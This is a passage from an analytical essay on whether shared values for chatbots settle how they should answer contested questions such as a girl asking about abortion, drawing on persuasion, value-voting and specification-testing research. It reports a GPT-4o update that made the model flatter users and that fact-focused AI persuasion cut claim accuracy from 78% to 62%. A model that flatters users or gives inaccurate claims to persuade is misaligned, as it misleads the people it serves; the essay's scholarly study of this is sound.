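Arguing from the other side's values can change minds only if people do it, and few did in Feinberg and Willer's studies. They asked 93 liberals who favored same-sex marriage to write an argument that would persuade conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance to win $50. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, while 74% appealed to liberal values and 34% contradicted conservative ones, for example by telling readers that their religion should have no part in the law. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language, only 8% appealed to a liberal value.

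People recognize a reframed argument more easily than they write one. Feinberg and Willer showed new participants both versions, and 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side. But a fifth of those liberals and 6% of those conservatives would not have sent it. So about half of all the liberals and four-fifths of all the conservatives both saw its advantage and were willing to use it.

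Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied why some people refuse to argue from the other side's values. They asked 249 American liberals to imagine giving a workshop on the environment to local conservatives, and to choose between an opening message in liberal terms and one in conservative terms. Of these, 73% chose the conservative message, mostly because they thought it would work. Those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. Even those who chose the conservative message generally felt more honest about the liberal one.

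People who refuse to argue from the other side's values have a point. A liberal who tells conservatives that the uninsured are unclean may win a vote for universal health care but also strengthen a way of talking about sick people that she hates. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla connect this reluctance to Tetlock's work on taboos, because borrowing the other side's values, even as a tactic, can feel wrong to someone with strong convictions. An activist who feels this way is unlikely to describe a rule for a chatbot to opponents in their terms, and she may distrust a colleague who does.

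### Chatbots that argue from values

A chatbot isn't held back by reluctance and can produce an argument for any position, reframed in the other side's values, in seconds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well such arguments work. In their study, 76,977 adults in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

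The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which told the model to connect the position to the audience's core moral values, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views at length and argues only afterward. Reframing may still have moved people, but by less than 8.3 points.

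Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional checkable claim the model made. This suggests that many people's positions depend on what they believe about the world. People who share a value but expect a law to have different effects will find a list of figures more relevant than an appeal to that value. But when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

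Hackenburg and colleagues covered a wide range of policy issues, and for the first part of their work they chose ones with moderate public support. Abortion differs from most of these because few people's views on whether a fetus is a person depend on statistics. Information may therefore have a smaller advantage over appeals to values in disputes of that kind, or none. Moral reframing may also have done poorly because the models guessed people's values wrongly.

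### Guessing the other side's values

Earlier experimenters had mostly assumed that a conservative would respond to purity or loyalty. To test what happens when such a guess is wrong, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) identified each person's top moral value and then showed people climate messages that did or did not match it. Their June preprint, *Red, blue, and morally alike*, reports three experiments with 3,455 people, two of them on politically balanced samples that matched the census.

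Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Across the political spectrum, messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern about the climate, support for climate policies and belief that action could help. Messages based on a wrong assumption about the person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

An invented example shows why this could make the usual form of reframing fail. Suppose 60 of every 100 conservatives rank care first, 15 purity and 25 something else. A message that matches a reader's top value moves her 2 points toward the position, and any other message moves her 1 point away.

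| Message sent to 100 conservatives | Matches | Misses | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity message to everyone | 15 | 85 | −0.55 |
| Care message to everyone | 60 | 40 | +0.80 |
| Ask each person first, then match | 100 | 0 | +2.00 |

With these numbers, a message does harm unless it matches the values of more than a third of its readers. A campaigner who believes the standard account of conservative morality would send the purity message and lose support. She might then conclude that the two sides are too divided to agree, even though most of the audience would share her own top value.

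The preprint is the best support in this literature for the idea that opponents share values, since people on both sides gave the same answer when asked what mattered most to them. It also gives reason to doubt that sharing a value is enough to produce agreement. Kim and colleagues mention an analysis in which Feinberg and Willer found that environmental campaigns already appeal mostly to care. If most conservatives value care most, they have been hearing the right argument for years, yet they are still less concerned about the climate than liberals are. They may doubt the predictions, or distrust whoever is speaking. They may also think first of the miner who will lose his job, which would be a difference in the value's reach. On abortion, both sides could rank care first and still disagree about whether it covers the fetus.

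The closest anyone has come to testing this on abortion is a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues (2022), which combined values elicitation with moral reframing. According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, the conversations were tailored to the moral values each person expressed, and they increased support for abortion rights. This suggests that even positions on abortion can respond to a good argument from a person's own values. But the conversations all argued for the same side. Opponents of abortion would not consider a dispute defused just because the other side had become better at persuading people, and they would object strongly if the company's chatbot held conversations like these with its users.

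Reframing could be more useful to a company that had already found a rule and wanted both sides to accept it. If the rule is that the chatbot leaves the choice to the girl and helps her find an older person she trusts, the company could present it to conservatives as respect for elders and family, and to liberals as respect for her freedom. Both descriptions would be accurate, and neither side would need to adopt the other's values. These experiments offer little guidance on whether that would work. They measured support for policies and candidates, and hardly any participants read both versions of an argument, whereas anyone who cared about the chatbot's rule could read both.

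## Whether the agreed values mean the same thing to everyone

A company that describes its rule to conservatives as respect for elders and to liberals as respect for freedom knows it is offering two descriptions, but a single sentence can have the same effect without anyone planning it. Suppose a pastor and a clinic volunteer both endorse "The chatbot should help the girl find wise people to talk to." The pastor means the girl's grandmother and the youth minister, while the volunteer means a nurse or a friend who once faced the same decision. Both are sincere, a survey would count them as agreeing, and each might wrongly think the other now shares their view.

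This is verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence but apply it differently. The pastor and the volunteer both use the word "wise" but have different criteria for who deserves it. Other people share the criteria but disagree about whom the value covers, as when two people want the chatbot to protect the vulnerable and only one of them counts the fetus as vulnerable. If the agreement in the 2023 trial was mostly verbal, the third of the five premises fails, and the old dispute would return the first time a chatbot acted on the agreed cards.

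### Words that people go on fighting over

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that using some concepts, such as art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Neither side is confused, and a dictionary wouldn't settle the dispute, because each side has good reasons for its use of the concept but none that compel the other to give up its own.

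Gallie set out conditions that explain why people can agree on a value and still dispute what it means. The word must be a term of praise, so that every side wants to claim it. What it praises must have several parts, which people can rank differently. One person calls a country democratic mainly because its citizens can throw out the government, and another because they take part in running it. New circumstances must also be able to change what counts, and the word's users must know that others use it differently.

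Gallie added a condition to exclude disputes that arise only because a word has two unrelated meanings. All sides must trace their use of the word back to an example whose authority they all accept. Two people who argue about a bank, when one means the river and the other the money, will stop once they notice. Christians accept the life of Jesus as their shared example but disagree about what following it asks of them. The girl in the trial's question introduces herself as a Christian, so a chatbot told to respect her faith would face this disagreement, which is one of Gallie's four examples.

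Disputes over what a shared value means can end. Hardly anyone who praises democracy today thinks it can exclude women from voting, though many once did. People can agree on how a word applies in some cases while still disputing others. A developer who learns that everybody wants a chatbot to be fair still has to find out whether people agree on what fairness means in the case a user is asking about.

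### What comes to mind

Psychologists study the same problem by asking people for examples. Gregory Maio, Paul Hanel and their colleagues call the concrete behavior that someone associates with a value its "instantiation". In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), they asked 630 students in Brazil, India and Britain for behavior that exemplified various values. Earlier research had found that the importance people place on values varies more within countries than between them. The examples also varied a great deal within each country, but they differed between the three countries in several meaningful ways.

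A second study, with 677 students, complicates this. The researchers gave people examples and asked which value each one came from. They could match an example to its value even when only students in another country had thought of it. So the students seemed to agree on what the values meant in the abstract but to think of different examples first.

That is fairly good news for people who believe in shared values, because someone who hears the other side's example may well recognize it. But the examples that come to mind first also affect what people do. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio and colleagues found that people who had just thought about a typical example of equality later behaved in a more egalitarian way than people who had thought about an unusual one. A person can sincerely hold a value but act on it mainly in cases that resemble the examples she usually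 thinks of.

Neither paper compared political opponents, and the students were not asked to recognize examples they objected to. It takes a little imagination to recognize someone else's way of being helpful as helpfulness. But a pastor who hears an abortion clinic volunteer offer "driving a patient to her appointment" as an example of protecting life will understand what she means and still reject the example.

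### Sentences that nobody would refuse

The public vote that Klingefjord and colleagues criticize for its vague principles shows how a fair procedure can end up selecting rules whose wording people agree on, even if they understand it differently. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 proposals. Software then sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted.

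The researchers wanted to avoid rules that a majority liked and a minority hated, so they scored each sentence by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring sentences until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's own list of principles, which put the cutoff at 0.723. A sentence equally popular in both groups would need about 85% support in each. If everyone in one group agreed, more than 72% of the other would still have to agree.

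Some invented figures for the girl's question show what this rewards.

| Sentence | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should tell her where the nearest clinic is if she asks | 95% | 35% | 0.33 |
| The AI should help her find wise people to talk to | 92% | 90% | 0.83 |
| The AI should always do the right thing | 97% | 96% | 0.93 |

The score excludes sentences that one group rejects, as its designers intended. But it can't distinguish a sentence that both groups support with the same meaning in mind from one that each interprets in its own way, and the second kind is more likely to score well.

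The researchers started the vote with 21 sentences of their own, as examples of what a rule might look like, and marked eight as potentially controversial. One said that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither ranking is among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The sentences about free speech and about the needs of marginalized communities are missing too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process didn't address conflicts between principles and left the trade-offs to the model.

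Klingefjord and colleagues could have chosen better evidence for their complaint, though. They list six sentences as shared "values" that the process surfaced, including "The AI should always do the right thing". Only one of the six, about stating proven facts, clearly went into the final 75 principles. Another, about rectifying historical injustices, was one of the researchers' deliberately controversial suggestions and was left out. The final list does contain plenty of vague principles, such as choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". But the principles about the model identifying itself as an AI, asking for clarification and being accessible to people with disabilities are specific, and the agreement on those is probably real.

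Huang and colleagues took the vote as a sign that people mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. They measured division on each sentence as 1 minus the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing, and the median was 0.25. If nobody passed, a score of 0.25 means about 87% were on one side and 13% on the other. That is low, but it describes only the sentences people happened to write. If participants had each proposed a reply to the girl and voted on those, the median might have been very different.

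### The same charge against the cards

In Klingefjord and colleagues' method, a value has to be specific enough for sharing it to mean something, and it should be easy to check who holds it and where its boundaries lie. They say the criteria on their cards are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

Their best answer to a skeptic is three cards about honesty, one about the limits of the speaker's evidence, one about being understood and one about saying what feels true. A man who blurts out to his brother that the marriage is a mistake might satisfy the third card but not the other two. The cards show a difference that the word "honesty" had hidden, instead of leaving people to agree only on the word.

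So the format can do what its inventors claim. Whether the trial's cards did it is less certain. The honesty cards illustrate a definition, are written in the first person, and carry no claim that a participant produced them. The paper also prints some cards in the trial's own style, and they are looser. One is the "Inspiring Discipline" card, with its examples, role models and strategies. A father who thinks of boot camp and a mother who thinks of piano practice could both approve every line. Most of the card would still make sense with "patience" or "thrift" in place of "discipline", which suggests that the list adds little to the title. (One line on "Igniting Curiosity" refers to moments when the user's eyes light up, which a chatbot reading text will struggle to notice.)

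Other participants gave more definite criteria. One, from the abortion question, is whether the chatbot can help the person see her life through the eyes of someone older. That rules out many replies, and the pastor and the volunteer would probably agree on which ones.

A language model writes the text of the cards, which Edelman and Klingefjord say makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card. They see this as an advantage, and it may be one, because a hostile phrase can put people off an idea they would otherwise accept. But it could also lead people to agree on the wording without agreeing on the values behind it. Edelman and Klingefjord were aware of a related danger, which they called "leading the witness". The chatbot limits the vocabulary of the debate and helps people put their thoughts into words, so it might give them cards that don't represent their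 true position.

### "Only with fellow Christians"

In the trial's one published interview, a participant notices this as it happens. She is the woman who began by saying that the girl would be committing murder and ended up with the "Religious Adherence" card.

She wrote in her first message that life is sacred and that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and the chatbot repeated both ideas back to her. When it asked for a personal story, she argued instead from the commandment against killing. People had ways of aborting babies in ancient times, she wrote, and God never said that babies were exempt. She assumes everyone in the conversation accepts the rule against killing, and her point is clearly about whom it protects. The chatbot thanked her and asked about decisions in which her faith had guided her, and the sacredness of life didn't come up again.

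She later said that she now thinks about how others would feel, and that she remembered being scared and worried. According to the finished card, ChatGPT should attend to situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that align with those beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits other people's feelings, which she had mentioned.

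She accepted the card only for Christian users, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. She could accept the wording "help the user adhere to their religious beliefs" as a description of what she wanted for the girl, but a Muslim participant who approved the same wording would want the chatbot to help Muslims too.

Of the four ways of sharing a value, only reach visibly failed here, because she limits the value to Christians and the card applies it to everyone. Her reason for the limit suggests that the criteria also differed. Under the card, the chatbot should help with a belief because it is the user's, but she wants it to help because the belief is true. The two criteria lead to the same response for users who share her religion and opposite responses for many others. Weight was not tested, because nobody asked her what she would give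 up for religious adherence.

Even her amended version has a dispute inside it, as Gallie would have predicted. The table applies the card to three users.

| User | What the card asks of the chatbot | Would she accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Christian whose church condemns abortion | Help her follow that teaching | Yes |
| A Muslim who wants to keep a fast | Help her keep it | No, by her own account |
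| A Christian whose church leaves the decision to the woman | Help her decide in the way her church teaches | Almost certainly not |

The third user is a fellow Christian, and could easily be the girl in the question, who never says what her church teaches.

The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only its interactions with her. That made the sentence much easier to accept, because it now meant roughly that the chatbot should respect *my* beliefs when it talks to *me*. Everyone in the country could accept that without sharing a value, just as two children who each say "I should get the last slice" are not in agreement.

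A defender could reply, perhaps rightly, that helping every user with their own faith is a good common rule that many religious Americans would support as a matter of religious freedom. But it is a rule about tolerance, and she had rejected it when the chatbot offered it, saying that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion.

Her card then lost to another in the same part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasizes the user's personal conscience and relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a further step away from ideology. But she had told the interviewer that when Christians don't know what to do, the Bible tells them. Someone with that view might accept a card about conscience if she took conscience to mean a mind formed by scripture, while a more liberal Christian might accept it because she took it to mean deciding for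 oneself.

### When two cards become one

The researchers needed to know when two participants held the same value, so that the graph wouldn't contain duplicate cards. A language model compared each new card with the existing ones and could treat two as the same only if four conditions held. People following either card would attend to exactly the same things. Each card's writer would feel that the other card fully captured what she cared about. Both cards would have about the same level of detail. The writers would regard any remaining difference as an oversight they wanted to correct.

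These conditions are much stricter than requiring both cards to be about religion. Edelman and Klingefjord had earlier put the idea more simply, saying that two values are identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. That is a good definition of real agreement, but the language model had to judge from the text of the cards what the people who wrote them would feel and choose. The woman's condition about fellow Christians wasn't in the text of her card. If a Muslim participant had written the same four lines, all four conditions would have seemed to hold, and the system would have recorded one value with two supporters.

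Merging by hand has the same weakness. In the public vote, Huang and colleagues had three people independently combine similar sentences and then settle their differences by discussion. They dropped "The AI should be fair", treating it as already covered by "The AI must be fair and impartial". But someone who thinks fairness means giving more help to people who start with less wants the AI to be fair and, in one sense, partial.

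The finding that 95% of people felt well represented by a substitute card proves less if people readily accept descriptions of themselves. The psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment on this in his 1949 paper *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. He gave the 39 students in his class a personality test and, a week later, handed each student what he said were the results. Every student received the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book. One said that the reader was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. The students rated how well the statements revealed their personality on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was about 4.3, and all but five students gave a 4 or a 5.

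Forer's horoscope therefore had 87% approval. In the trial, where Klingefjord and colleagues also counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Unlike a horoscope, the cards were based on what people had just told the chatbot, and the woman with the religious card shows that participants could object. But the trial had no test like Forer's, in which everyone unknowingly received the same description, so it is unknown what share of participants would have approved a card that didn't fit them.

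What the 95% means depends heavily on how many people would accept a card that doesn't fit. Suppose everyone whose card really matched the substitute accepted it, and a share *a* of the others did too. The proportion of correct merges is then (0.95 − *a*)/(1 − *a*). That is 90% if half of people accept a card that doesn't fit, 75% if eight in ten do, and 50% if nine in ten do, which is roughly the rate in Forer's classroom.

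### Stories that run one way

The arrows in the graph have a similar gap, because they are based on stories GPT-4 wrote about people changing their values. The story about discipline and curiosity started from the idea that both values were really about achievement and personal growth.

Many parents value discipline because it helps a child grow. Others value it because a child should respect her teachers, or because she will one day have to get up for work whether or not the work interests her. For them, curiosity isn't a better way to get what they want from discipline. But the story's narrator says that growth was the point all along, and readers are asked only whether he became wiser. Given what he wanted, he did, so a parent who values discipline for other reasons could say yes without thinking that curiosity should replace discipline in her own house.

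The opposite story would also be easy to write. A man spends years chasing whatever interests him and ends up with a half-built telescope and an unplayed guitar. He starts practicing the guitar for twenty minutes every evening, and after a few months he can play. He realizes that he wanted his curiosity to lead somewhere, and that discipline gets him there. Most readers would probably call him wiser too.

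Neither the paper nor the Meaning Alignment Institute's online report says whether participants ever read the reverse story for a pair. The report says that readers could answer that the change had made the narrator less wise. It also says that the researchers discarded two "bidirectional" arrows, which could mean either that some pairs had stories in both directions or that readers disagreed about one story. If each pair had only one story, persuasive writing would produce about the same low rate of disagreement.

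Showing each version of the story to half of the readers would settle this. If 80% call the man who moves to curiosity wiser, and 15% say the same of the man who moves to discipline, they agree about the two values. If the figures are 80% and 70%, they agree that people in stories like these become wiser, whichever value they move to. The trial averaged at most 15 judgments for each arrow, which is too few for this test, and a larger trial would need to plan for it.

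The institute has acknowledged this principle elsewhere, in discussing its hope that a future superintelligent AI could extend the graph while people check its reasoning. According to the report, this would work only if an AI could not produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. GPT-4 already wrote fluently in 2023, so the condition was worth testing then.

### A slightly more abstract question

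The Meaning Alignment Institute calls what the chatbot should consider "a slightly more abstract question" than how it should reply, and finds it encouraging that people agree on it much more. To some extent, the greater agreement follows logically from the question being more abstract.

Here are four claims about what the chatbot should do for the girl: it should give her the number of a clinic, put her in touch with people who can help, take account of her need for support, and do right by her. Anyone who accepts one of these claims for the usual reasons will accept the ones after it, because each requires less than the one before. Agreement can therefore only grow along the list, and nearly everybody accepts the last claim. The same would happen with a list that began with the number of a pregnancy support center, and it would end with the same claim.

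Support that rises as statements become more general is therefore weak evidence that opponents share a value. There would be stronger evidence if each side separately used the statement they agreed on to decide how an AI should reply, and their replies were similar.

The institute has a partial answer. It says its arrows point toward more comprehensive values, not more general ones, and that the cards are all about equally detailed because the same interview produced them. If so, a card can't win just by being vaguer than its neighbors. But this applies only to movement from one card to another. The answers become more abstract earlier, after people have said what they want the girl to hear and the chatbot asks them what it should consider instead.

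### Telling real agreement from verbal agreement

A quick way to check whether a value has a clear meaning is to ask whether anyone would reject it. Developers learn nothing from support for "always do the right thing," because nobody wants an AI that sometimes does the wrong thing on purpose. "Religious Adherence" does better, because the woman it came from rejected it as a rule for everyone. The check is too crude to use alone, since hardly anyone would reject "The AI should not endorse torture," which has a fairly clear meaning.

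Researchers could learn more from examples. They could ask supporters and opponents of abortion who endorse the same card to describe three replies that would follow it, then see whether strangers could tell which side wrote which. Given the research by Hanel and colleagues, each side should also rate the other's examples. People can come up with different examples and still recognize each other's, so different lists don't prove that the meanings differ. If the pastor reads "a nurse at the clinic" and agrees that she could be one of the girl's wise people, he and the volunteer agree more than it seemed. If he says that isn't what he meant, they agree only on the words.

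The most informative test uses new cases. Participants read a card, a user's message and two possible replies, then say which reply follows the card better, regardless of which they prefer. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time. The important comparison is between how often pairs from the same side agree and how often pairs from opposite sides do, as in these invented results.

| Agreement between two people on the same side | Agreement between two people on opposite sides | Likely explanation |
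|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | The card means much the same to everyone |
| 90% | 55% | Each side has its own reading, so the agreement is verbal |
| 58% | 56% | The card is too vague to guide anybody |

Without the first column, a researcher would probably mistake the third result for a political disagreement. The remedies differ because a vague card needs more detail, while adding detail to a card with two readings is likely to lose one side's support.

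In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a similar check, in which it would generate replies from the cards and ask users whether the replies represented the values as they had meant them. The 2024 paper reports no such check. Asking each person about her own card also would not show whether two people who approved the same card meant the same thing by it, which is the main question.

Much would depend on who chose the cases. If they were all messages about homework, nearly any card would look shared. A fair set would include the girl who wants nobody in her family to know, the Muslim user, and the Christian whose church permits what the participant's church forbids. Each side could contribute half of the cases, since opponents are usually good at thinking of situations where the other side's reading of a sentence would alarm them.

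## Whether agreement on a value settles how the AI should behave

Even a card that passed every such test might not end the dispute. The pastor and the clinic volunteer could read it the same way, agree in every case about which replies follow it, and still disagree about which of those replies the chatbot should give. The fourth premise, that people who accept a card will pick out the same replies as good ones, can therefore fail even when the agreement on the card is real.

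### Democracy in general and in Tallahassee

Political scientists found this gap between principle and application long before chatbots existed. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, James Prothro and Charles Grigg (1960) questioned 244 registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 95% and 98% agreed with each general principle, such as that voters should choose public officials by majority vote and that the minority should be free to criticize the majority's decisions. Prothro and Grigg then asked the same voters about ten specific statements, each of which the researchers believed either followed from the principles or contradicted them. On each of the ten, fewer than 90% answered in line with the principles. The table paraphrases seven of the statements.

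| Question | Share whose answer fitted the principles |
|---|---|
| May a Black citizen who wins the election for mayor take office? | 81% |
| May someone give a speech for government ownership of railroads and big industries? | 79% |
| May someone give a speech against churches and religion? | 63% |
| May people who know little about an issue vote on it in a city referendum? | 49% |
| May a Communist who wins the election for mayor take office? | 46% |
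| May an admitted Communist give a speech for Communism? | 44% |
| May people who pay no taxes vote in a city referendum on spending tax money? | 21% |

These voters weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Someone who expected a Communist mayor to abolish elections might want to keep him out to protect majority rule. Prothro and Grigg decided which answers followed from the principles, and their respondents had no chance to argue. Voters with more schooling gave those answers much more often, which could mean that they reasoned better or that they had learned which answers professors wanted.

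The disagreement also did less damage than the table suggests. About 42% of the Tallahassee voters would have barred a Black candidate from running for mayor, but one had campaigned there a few months earlier and, according to Prothro and Grigg, nobody tried to stop him. They concluded that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them. A company can't rely on such apathy, because its chatbot has to answer the girl's message when it arrives, and anybody who dislikes the answer can post a screenshot.

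### Two replies under one card

Here are two invented replies to the girl that fit "Faith-anchored personal growth", the card about conscience and personal faith that ranked above "Religious Adherence" in the trial. The first offers a pregnancy support center:

> Your faith clearly matters to you, so I suggest bringing this to God before anybody else, by praying, reading, and listening to your conscience about the child you are carrying. If you would like company, I can help you find a pregnancy support center nearby.

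The second offers a clinic:

> Your faith clearly matters to you, so you could bring this to God before anybody else, by praying, reading, and listening to your conscience about the life you feel called to. If you would like company, I can help you find a clinic where a nurse will answer your questions.

Both replies take her faith seriously and leave the decision to her conscience. On a fair reading of the card, the pastor has to admit that the clinic reply follows it, and the volunteer has to admit the same about the center reply. But they still rank the replies in opposite orders. The replies differ only in the considerations they raise and whom they suggest she visit, and the card covers neither.

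A defender of the method could say that one card was never meant to settle the reply alone. If "Informed Autonomy" is added, a reply that mentions only one kind of help starts to look incomplete, so the chatbot should offer both the center and the clinic. That may well be the best reply available. But the pastor still sees a machine directing a girl to a place where, in his view, her child will die, and the volunteer sees it presenting a center that won't provide an abortion as an equal source of advice. More cards would narrow the choice further, but eventually one would have to specify whether to mention the clinic, and there is no reason to expect both sides to endorse that card.

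Agreement on a value settles an AI's behavior well enough when people don't much care which of the replies that fit the value they get. This is true of most messages. For example, parents who agree that a chatbot should encourage a child's curiosity would accept a suggestion about telescopes or one about dinosaurs. On abortion, people care a great deal, because the value leaves open the same choice they were already fighting about.

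Training would not close the gap either. If raters scored replies by how well they follow the winning card, the center reply and the clinic reply would tie, and the chatbot would learn to prefer whichever one the raters liked for other reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest generating a reply for each card that applies and teaching the model to prefer replies based on wiser cards. This would rank a reply written for "Faith-anchored personal growth" above one written for "Religious Adherence", but it would not rank two replies written for the same card.

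The graph would not show such a dispute either. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models or a vote where a cycle in the graph reveals a dispute, but a dispute that begins only after everybody has accepted the card produces no cycle. They also note that they asked participants which values they would use themselves in replying, and that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ. A pastor could think it right for a friend to tell the girl frankly what abortion is, and be horrified to see a company's software do it.

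Published commitments allow the same disagreement. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says OpenAI won't allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". The pastor and the volunteer could both agree to these commitments. The volunteer would consider the address of a licensed clinic safety-critical, since a desperate girl without it may try something dangerous, while the pastor would consider the clinic itself dangerous.

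### How models apply written rules

The same problem arises inside a company, even if its staff agree about abortion. A paid worker or another model must judge which replies are better or safer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl and colleagues (2025) call this judge's latitude "alignment discretion". They take the idea from law, where officials use discretion when the rules conflict or don't decide a case. They measured how people and models exercised this discretion in datasets that developers use to make models safer, and found that models trained on the data developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles. They think this calls into question the purpose of having principles.

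*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases that the rules for AI behavior don't settle. The researchers generated more than 300,000 messages, each forcing a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness to poorer customers and running a business effectively. They sent the messages to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each reply favored each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

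The figure of seventy thousand can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke it. Some of the divergence could also come from real differences between the companies' rules. The results for OpenAI's models are stronger evidence, since one published specification covers all of them. Frequent violations of that specification were 5 to 13 times as common on the messages where the twelve models diverged most. When the researchers asked three leading models to judge whether replies complied with the specification, the models agreed only moderately. So even judges that belong to no party or church differ on what a carefully written text requires, at least when its principles conflict.

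The natural remedy for ambiguous rules is to write better ones. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Luxi He and colleagues, compares AI rules with statutes. It argues that legal systems explicitly deal with ambiguity both when they write rules and when they apply them, while AI training does so at neither stage. To address both, the researchers repeatedly rewrote ambiguous rules until interpreters agreed more about what the rules required, much as a government agency refines its regulations. They also gave models instructions for applying the rules, modeled on the canons that courts use to interpret statutes, which limit judges' discretion. On 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots, both remedies made the judgments of a panel of models more consistent.

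He and his colleagues describe these results as showing initial promise, which seems right. In a political dispute, though, wording a value so that models apply it consistently may reduce agreement on it. If a developer added "and never mention a clinic unless the user asks for one" to the faith card, every model on the panel would apply it in the same way, but the volunteer would withdraw her support.

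A model can break a rule even when everyone agrees on what the rule means. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The paper cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's specification discouraged this. According to the company, an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, which could have happened without any disagreement at OpenAI about sycophancy. Two sides that agreed on a card and on the replies it required would still have to check how the released model behaved.

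### Truth and neutrality by executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that writes agreed values into rules for AI. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

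Hardly any opponent of the order wants a chatbot that lies or campaigns, and some of the order's complaints are easy to accept, such as the one about a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. But the order also counts building in concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological distortion. Both sides can cite its first principle, truth-seeking, on this point. A sociologist who regards systemic racism as a well-supported finding would say that a truth-seeking model has to explain it, while a supporter of the order would say that the model has to stop presenting a contested theory as fact.

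They disagree partly about facts and partly about what counts as neutral, so a stronger commitment to either value would not help. An example closer to the girl's question is the statement that abortion is safer for the woman than childbirth, which US mortality statistics support. The volunteer would call it truthful and neutral because it compares death rates without taking a side. The pastor might accept the figures but say that a neutral speaker would not call a procedure safe after counting only one of the two lives. Leaving the statement out would satisfy him, but she would see it as suppressing a relevant fact for ideological reasons, which the order also forbids.

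The White House budget office's follow-up memorandum of December 2025 does little to define a neutral answer. It gives agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and asks them to get documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions, along with a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. This is a sensible way to run procurement, and it avoids having officials write model answers on abortion. It also postpones the argument over what counts as neutral until someone has to decide whether a user's complaint is justified.

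The dispute has spread beyond procurement. In an order on state AI laws, signed the day the memorandum was released, Trump objected to Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. Supporters of the law could answer that a model that underrates qualified applicants because of their race is already producing false results. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey appealed to accuracy, but people who agreed with the ranking could do the same, and others might think a neutral chatbot should refuse to rank presidents at all.

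### Agreeing on the case without the reason

If values leave so much open, people may do better to start with particular cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that people who can't agree on fundamental principles often agree on what to do in a particular case. They may all want to protect an endangered species, though one believes humans owe it something, another worries about the ecosystem, and a third hopes it will yield a medicine. Judges routinely reach this kind of agreement, which lets them settle a case without declaring anyone's deepest convictions mistaken. Sunstein also describes the reverse, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. His examples include people who know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

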